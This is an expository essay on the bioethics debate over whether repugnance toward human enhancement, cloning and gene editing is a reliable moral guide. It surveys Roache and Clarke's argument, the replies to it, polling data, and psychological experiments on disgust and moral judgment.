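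Some observers told NPR (2025) that American policy could loosen under the Trump administration, but making gene-edited babies was still illegal in September 2026. That month, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiled Origin Genomics, a startup that wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Cathy Tie founded it after her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 amid what Undark (2026) reports she called "co-founder conflict".

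These laws place the burden of argument where Kass wanted it, on those who would go ahead. But a liberal can explain why without mentioning human nature. Heritable editing may harm someone other than the person who decides on it, because the edited child bears the risks of a procedure she did not choose. The laws are therefore compatible with Roache and Clarke's step about harm. Roache and Clarke would find Article 13 harder to explain, because it also stops consenting adults from changing only themselves.

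### Whether repugnance fades

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about the morality of cloning nearly every year since 2001. The table gives the percentage who called cloning morally wrong in selected years.

| Year | Cloning humans | Cloning animals |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 88% | 63% |
| 2003 | 90% | 68% |
| 2010 | 88% | 63% |
| 2018 | 81% | 57% |
| 2023 | 84% | 61% |
| 2026 | 86% | 64% |

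Most of the decline in repugnance that these figures suggested in 2018 has since reversed. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 27% of Americans found animal cloning acceptable in May 2026, the lowest share on record. Acceptance of human cloning was similarly low among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Gallup also finds that the broader trend towards permissive moral views has largely leveled off or pulled back, although Americans still accept most of the behaviors it tracks more than they did 25 years ago.

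These figures are reassuring about Levin's worry. After a quarter of a century of public argument, Americans are about as opposed to cloning people as they were at the start. The figures are weaker evidence against Roache and Clarke's forecast that repugnance would fade as people used enhancements and met others who had, because nobody has grown up around human clones. Animal cloning is a somewhat better test, because scientists have done it since Dolly, but few people knowingly meet a cloned animal. Gallup's list of behaviors includes no enhancements.

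In vitro fertilization (IVF) fits the forecast much better, and Gallup finds that Americans now widely accept it. Roache and Savulescu describe how Raymond Vande Wiele objected to IVF so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, then became co-director of an IVF clinic about a decade later, in 1983. But habit may not be the whole explanation, since people also saw healthy children and grateful parents, which gave them a reason to change their minds. Reflection is working as Roache and Clarke hope if repugnance fades because people learn that a practice does little harm, but if it fades merely because they see the practice every day, the change is no evidence of whether the practice is right.

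### How the authors developed the argument

Clarke and Roache (2012), in *Introducing transformative technologies into democratic societies*, turn the prediction that attitudes will change into advice for governments. They imagine a democratic government with mainly liberal values and a population divided between liberals and conservatives. The government wants to introduce enhancement, cloning or stem cell research, by consensus if possible. Clarke and Roache draw on moral psychology to understand the intuitions and emotions behind conservative objections, and recommend incremental changes in social practices that will weaken those objections over the long term.

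This advice fits awkwardly with the 2009 paper, in which Roache and Clarke asked bioconservatives to bring their intuitions into open debate. A government that follows the 2012 plan could win bioconservatives' agreement without answering their objections. They might fairly call this manipulation, especially if the government did not tell them its purpose. Gradual change can also inform people, as it did with IVF. The government would be easier to defend if it published its plan and stayed ready to reverse it. But a conservative government could use the same method to strengthen repugnance, so the method cannot show which side is right.

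Others have looked for a different way to regulate technology when moral disagreement persists. In *Regulating Genome Editing*, Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019) describe an "elitist" approach, inspired by Joshua Greene's moral psychology, that addresses people's preferences at an abstract theoretical level. As their subtitle indicates, they favor "enlightened democratic governance" instead.

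Four years after the advice to governments, Roache and Savulescu tried to understand what conservatives want to protect. In their view, Kass and Sandel oppose enhancement out of respect for "established wisdom", the accumulated wisdom of earlier generations. Roache and Savulescu find the same respect in Edmund Burke's 1790 defense of inherited institutions. Someone who trusts this wisdom has a reason to resist enhancement even if she cannot refute the case for it, because the tradition may reflect more experience than she or her opponents have.

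Roache and Savulescu doubt that established wisdom opposes enhancement. In a culture that has long valued intelligence and strength, people also come to want more of both, and traditions contain as much conflict as agreement. Bioconservatives cannot settle what tradition requires by consulting their intuitions, because intuitions differ between people and change over time. Roache and Savulescu expect people to grow more accepting of enhancement even if it is wrong, so a bioliberal victory by default would not show that bioliberals were right.

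Roache and Savulescu imagine a "factor X enhancement" to find out what bioconservatives object to. It would increase the qualities Kass and Sandel prize, such as wisdom, humility and an appreciation of life as a gift. Roache once asked Sandel whether he would object in principle to a safe and reliable enhancement of people's appreciation of giftedness. He doubted that such an enhancement was possible. The example is useful even if he was right, because anyone who would object to it must object to the method of change or to having too much of a good thing.

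Roache and Savulescu take both objections seriously. The first is that enhancement might encourage people to see one another as bundles of capacities to improve, much as people sometimes see a disability instead of the person who has it. They admit that Kass offers no evidence for this fear, but they find some support in research on how modern medicine can dehumanize patients. The second is that factor X enhancement might make people too alike. They draw on John Stuart Mill, who thought that a society needs original people to keep its best customs from becoming mechanical. They reply that some enhancements might increase originality, and that the danger of overshooting an ideal level is no reason to stop short of it.

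They conclude that neither objection justifies banning factor X enhancement outright, and they recommend caution and respect for established wisdom without paralysis. Both objections depend on facts about how enhancement would change a society. Roache and Savulescu concede that a study of enhancement's effects on originality might take many generations, and by then it would probably be too late to reverse them. This gives bioconservatives a case for going slowly that bioliberals can assess without sharing their repugnance.

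## Replies to the argument and experiments on disgust

Three philosophical works from 2015 and 2016 take up Roache and Clarke's questions, but none sets out to rebut their paper. Giubilini (2015), in *Don't Mind the Gap*, cites it when explaining why many philosophers distrust intuitions about new technology, and thanks Clarke for comments on earlier versions. Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, take their description of the two camps from Roache and Clarke. McConnell and Kennett answer Kass in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement* (2016), which Clarke co-edited, but their references do not include the paper.

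### Bioliberals' own intuitions

Giubilini argues that bioliberals depend on intuitions too. His first example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a woman will have a child with a mild disease if she conceives now, but a healthy child if she waits a few months. Most people think she should wait. Yet the first child would otherwise never exist, so she does not seem to harm him by conceiving him. It is therefore hard to say what she would be doing wrong. Parfit admitted that he could not find a theory that justified this intuition. According to Giubilini, John Harris and Julian Savulescu rely on it anyway when they argue that parents using IVF should select the best embryo. Roache and Clarke treat it as a warning sign when an intuition is hard to defend, so by their own standard this one needs examining as much as Kass's does.

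Giubilini's other example is the priority of liberty over equality. Critics fear that enhancement will widen the gap between those who can afford it and those who cannot. Bioliberals have replied that enhancements will soon be cheap, that they could help people born with genetic disadvantages, that liberty matters more than equality, and that we already let rich parents buy private schooling. Giubilini thinks some of these replies are incompatible with others, and suspects that bioliberals came up with them afterwards to defend an intuition that liberty should come first.

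His evidence for this is weak. The replies came from different people, and even one person can say without contradiction that the gap will not widen and that liberty would matter more if it did. A more revealing test would be to ask a bioliberal whether she would change her mind if enhancements stayed expensive.

Giubilini also defends intuitions, arguing that some of them are past reasoning that has become automatic. He cites experiments suggesting that people who keep resisting a temptation eventually think of the goal it threatens automatically, as soon as the temptation appears. Someone who recoils from cloning may likewise be drawing on earlier reflection about equality or the family. Roache and Clarke already allow for this, and it supports less than Kass claims. If reflection made the intuition wise, further reflection should be able to recover at least some of the reasons, and Giubilini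 sees no need for a separate faculty of wisdom. Prejudices can also become automatic through repetition, so the speed of a reaction does not show that good reasoning produced it.

He asks both camps to identify the intuitions behind their views and then justify them with arguments. He thinks bioconservatives are much better at identifying their intuitions. His advice is close to Roache and Clarke's, but he directs more of it at bioliberals.

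### Disgust that reflection has trained

McConnell and Kennett use the philosopher Karen Jones's distinction between tracking reasons and responding to them to work out when a feeling deserves authority. An animal tracks reasons if it generally does what it has reason to do, even if it cannot think about reasons. A shark's instincts usually lead it to suitable prey, but it will keep taking baited hooks because it cannot revise those instincts. A creature that responds to reasons can ask whether a feeling points to anything worth doing, and adjust.

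People have a reason to feel disgust at blood and internal organs, since contact with them can spread disease. A trainee surgeon still feels this disgust while operating, though she has a better reason to cut. At first she has to discount the feeling at every operation. After enough practice she stops feeling it, and her feelings again match her reasons. McConnell and Kennett conclude that disgust has authority only when people have trained and monitored it through reflection. Even then they advise caution, because it is safer to refuse good food than to eat bad food, and so disgust evolved to give false alarms.

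The surgeon's new feelings are trustworthy because she has an independent reason to operate and can see how her patients fare. Practice alone would not make them trustworthy, since a torturer presumably gets used to blood as well. The surgeon learns from results, like a nurse whose hunches have been corrected by events, but nobody can yet learn this way about new kinds of enhancement.

McConnell and Kennett also discuss Emily, a character invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Emily is sure she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she feels restless and sad, and quits. Later she realizes that the program never suited her and that her feelings were right. McConnell and Kennett point out that she might instead have realized that she had absorbed a stereotype about women in science. Her feelings on the day she quit would have been the same. Kass faces this difficulty when he treats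 revulsion at cloning as wise, because past revulsions that now look foolish presumably felt wise too. In 1912, for example, Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the conduct of militant suffragettes was "little short of nauseating".

### Partiality to humanity

Kahane and colleagues try to supply the kind of reason that Roache and Clarke asked bioconservatives for. They assume that the usual claim that human nature is valuable in itself fails, because nobody has explained why traits that evolution produced blindly should have such value. They start instead from the left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better.

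Cohen imagined a college that teaches only undergraduates. Admitting doctoral students would improve the teaching, but a longtime professor might object that the college would lose its identity. Similarly, a musician might keep the battered instrument she learned to play on. Cohen thought we could value human beings in this way, faults included. He would not want genetic manipulation to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because these traits belong to creatures we cherish and those creatures "are us".

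A racist could also say that he favors some people because they are like him. To answer this, Kahane and colleagues adapt Thomas Hurka's defense of partiality towards one's nation. Hurka thinks such partiality is reasonable when members of a group share a history and have produced something good together. Former SS comrades share a history, but it gives them no reason to favor each other. Humans have produced science and art together, and they share the history in which their distinctive capacities developed. A bioconservative could therefore admit that an enhancement would make people better and still have a reason to decline it, much as parents do not want to exchange their child for a more talented one.

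Kahane and colleagues then argue that this reason does not go far enough, partly because it is fairly weak. It might justify saving a human rather than an equally deserving alien from a fire, but the value of persons as such can outweigh it. Savulescu has argued, for example, that we need moral enhancement because a few people could now use biological weapons to cause a global catastrophe. Kahane and colleagues allow that partiality may count for more when we choose what kind of beings to create, since never existing harms nobody.

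Partiality also gives no reason to oppose enhancements that preserve what we value about being human. A longer life would let people continue characteristically human activities, and lifespans have already risen greatly over the past century without cutting anyone off from the rest of humanity. Even a radical change might be acceptable if it came slowly. An old woman may remember nothing of her early childhood, yet a chain of overlapping memories connects her to the child she was. A species could change completely through similar small steps.

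One can also doubt that partiality excludes enhanced people, because they would be our children and grandchildren and would inherit our history.

The remaining objection is to sudden, radical transformation. This is a real reason that a bioliberal can assess without feeling repugnance, so it meets Roache and Clarke's demand. But it does not justify the general ban they attribute to bioconservatives. Campbell and Nyholm, in their review of *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, call a companion chapter by the same three philosophers "a rather curious gift", because it offers bioconservatives an argument its own authors consider too weak.

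### Experiments that induce disgust

Psychologists have tested whether disgust from an irrelevant source makes people judge more harshly. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized 64 suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, which was "take" for some and "often" for the others. They also told the participants to forget the instruction, and analyzed only the responses of the 45 who did. These people read six stories about such things as bribery, shoplifting and sex between second cousins. Three of the stories contained their word, and the other three had similar content without it.

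A second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, chooses discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 (not at all morally wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong).

| Stories | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| Six transgressions, first experiment | 64.7 | 73.9 |
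| Six transgressions, second experiment | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| Dan and the student council | 2.7 | 14.0 |

The effect on the transgressions was much smaller the second time and statistically significant on only one of the two tests Wheatley and Haidt used. They also acknowledged that another unpleasant feeling might have had the same effect. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, later found some support for this. They had people judge offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature, and those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

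In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues reported similar results with other methods. Participants who sat at a filthy desk judged people in short stories more harshly than those who sat at a clean one. Other participants smelled a foul odor or watched a disgusting film clip.

The effect was smaller when Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* On average, disgusted participants judged more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect vanished (-0.01). They consider even the uncorrected figure an upper bound,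 because many of the experiments had confounds.

Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, then tested 1,412 people in two studies. They found no direct effect of disgust on the severity of judgments, regardless of how sensitive participants were to their own bodily states. The question is not fully settled, because Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, report that their newer meta-analysis supports the view that disgust somewhat amplifies moral judgments. They also combined 78 results and found that moral transgressions cause disgust, with a medium effect size of 0.55.

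McConnell and Kennett had used the hypnosis and dirty-desk experiments, with some caution, to argue against Kass that irrelevant disgust distorts moral judgment. If the true effect is close to zero, that objection is much weaker.

But May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, turns the small effect into a different objection. He compares disgust to tiredness, which can make someone slip in her grammar without changing what she knows about grammar. Disgust at most makes people slightly harsher about acts they already condemn, he argues, so it is no part of their understanding of morality and cannot be a source of wisdom. Even Dan's average of 14 is close to the harmless end of the scale. (An average can hide a few people who condemned him, however, and Wheatley and Haidt say that some did.)

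May concludes more than the experiments support. They produced disgust with a word or a smell that had nothing to do with the act, whereas Kass is talking about disgust at the act itself. A person could sensibly discount disgust caused by a smelly room and still take her revulsion at cloning seriously. May's better point is that if people feel disgust because they already believe something is wrong, the disgust is no further evidence for that belief. Salvo and colleagues' result shows that this often happens, though not that it always does.

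Roache and Clarke's argument depends much less on these experiments. They ask whether intuitions about enhancement are reliable, and an intuition can be unreliable even if disgust plays no part in it. May compares them with writers who presume that appeals to emotion are unreliable until reasoning supports them. This comparison makes Roache and Clarke sound stricter than they are, since they let people rely on an intuition until someone challenges it.

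### Reasons that come afterwards

Some of what the hypnotized participants wrote is more troubling for Roache and Clarke than the ratings are. Participants had looked for the reasons behind their repugnance, as Roache and Clarke recommend, and had made some up. One justified condemning Dan by writing, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another called him a "popularity-seeking snob".

Haidt had already described something similar, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. He and his colleagues asked people about taboo acts in stories designed to exclude harm, such as eating a dog that was already dead, or secret sex between adult siblings who use contraception. Many people said that incest risks birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out the contraception, they looked for another reason, and some ran out of reasons but would not change their minds. Haidt concludes that people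 usually use moral reasoning to defend judgments they have already made by intuition.

People in these interviews who were told that the siblings came to no harm may not have believed it. If they didn't, they still had a reason for their verdict, even if the interviewer would not accept it. May adds that the studies asked only how much the acts "bothered" people, so they do not show that disgust was responsible. He also notes that English speakers can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical without being able to say why. Being unable to explain a judgment is therefore not always a fault. But grammar is a favorable example, because what speakers accept largely settles what is grammatical, and few people on either side of the enhancement debate think that popular acceptance settles what is right.

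If people can invent reasons this easily, private reflection will not reliably separate wise repugnance from foolish repugnance. Other people can help, since a skeptical listener would soon ask what Dan was supposed to be up to. Roache and Clarke's first argument therefore depends more on their call for public debate than they say.

### Feelings about cloning and gene editing

Kass says that revulsion at human cloning is widespread. Polls do show widespread disapproval, but people can disapprove of cloning without feeling disgust. May (2016), in *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning*, gave 226 American internet users a short explanation of cloning and asked what they felt. Only 11.5% mentioned disgust or something like it before seeing a list of emotions, and 31% picked it from the list. Anxiety was the most common negative emotion, at 45%, and 68% felt interest or curiosity.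 Of the 107 people who thought cloning immoral, 59% picked disgust from the list.

May argues that this is not enough for Kass, who needs disgust to persuade undecided people. Some respondents may also have used "disgust" to mean disapproval. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and only 47% of respondents called cloning immoral, far fewer than in Gallup's polls. May suggests that his explanation dispelled some myths and that his scale let people express doubt.

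The anxiety May found is the more interesting result for Roache and Clarke's argument. People are usually anxious about what might happen, so their unease may be largely about consequences, and the availability and affect heuristics can distort how people judge those. May cites Roache and Clarke's paper to support examining where such intuitions come from and how reliable they are. However, his survey did not ask what people were anxious about, and it concerned cloning rather than enhancement.

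Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data on 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral matters more harshly than those who are not, with a modest correlation of 0.23. One might expect them to oppose enhancement too.

Halstead and Lewis (2020), in *Understanding Opposition to Human Gene Editing*, predicted this, and a journal accepted their analysis plan before they collected data. They asked 347 British adults how disgusting they found possible sources of infection and whether they would support gene editing. On average, participants favored editing to treat disease but leaned against using it to increase strength, intelligence, lifespan or attractiveness.

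Contrary to the prediction, more easily disgusted people were slightly more favorable to gene editing for both treatment and enhancement. Disgust sensitivity correlated with opposition at -0.20 for treatment and -0.18 for enhancement. The relationship held when Halstead and Lewis controlled for age, sex, education, trust in scientists and several other traits. Political conservatism did not predict opposition to either use. More easily disgusted people were, however, somewhat more opposed to genetically modified crops and cultured meat. Halstead and Lewis suggest that participants saw gene editing as a way to remove illness and imperfection, which might appeal to someone who dreads contamination.

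This is evidence against the simple explanation that people oppose enhancement because of a misfiring fear of germs. It has little bearing on Kass's claim, because Halstead and Lewis left out the part of their questionnaire that measures moral disgust, and a person who isn't disgusted by mold may still be disgusted by designer babies. It doesn't undermine Roache and Clarke's account either, since they attributed the aversion to fear of a dystopia, not of disease. A correlation of -0.18 also accounts for only about 3% of the variation in attitudes to enhancement.

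Borgdorf, Delanoue and colleagues held focus groups in the Netherlands, Germany, France and Slovenia for *Attitudes towards Genome Editing in Farmed Animals* (2026). They conclude that concerns rooted in disgust deserve deeper scrutiny, and that arguments about harm fail to address them. Roache and Clarke would welcome the scrutiny, but they expect public debate in a liberal society to focus largely on harm. If Borgdorf and colleagues are right, people who object out of disgust may lose such a debate without feeling that anyone has answered them.
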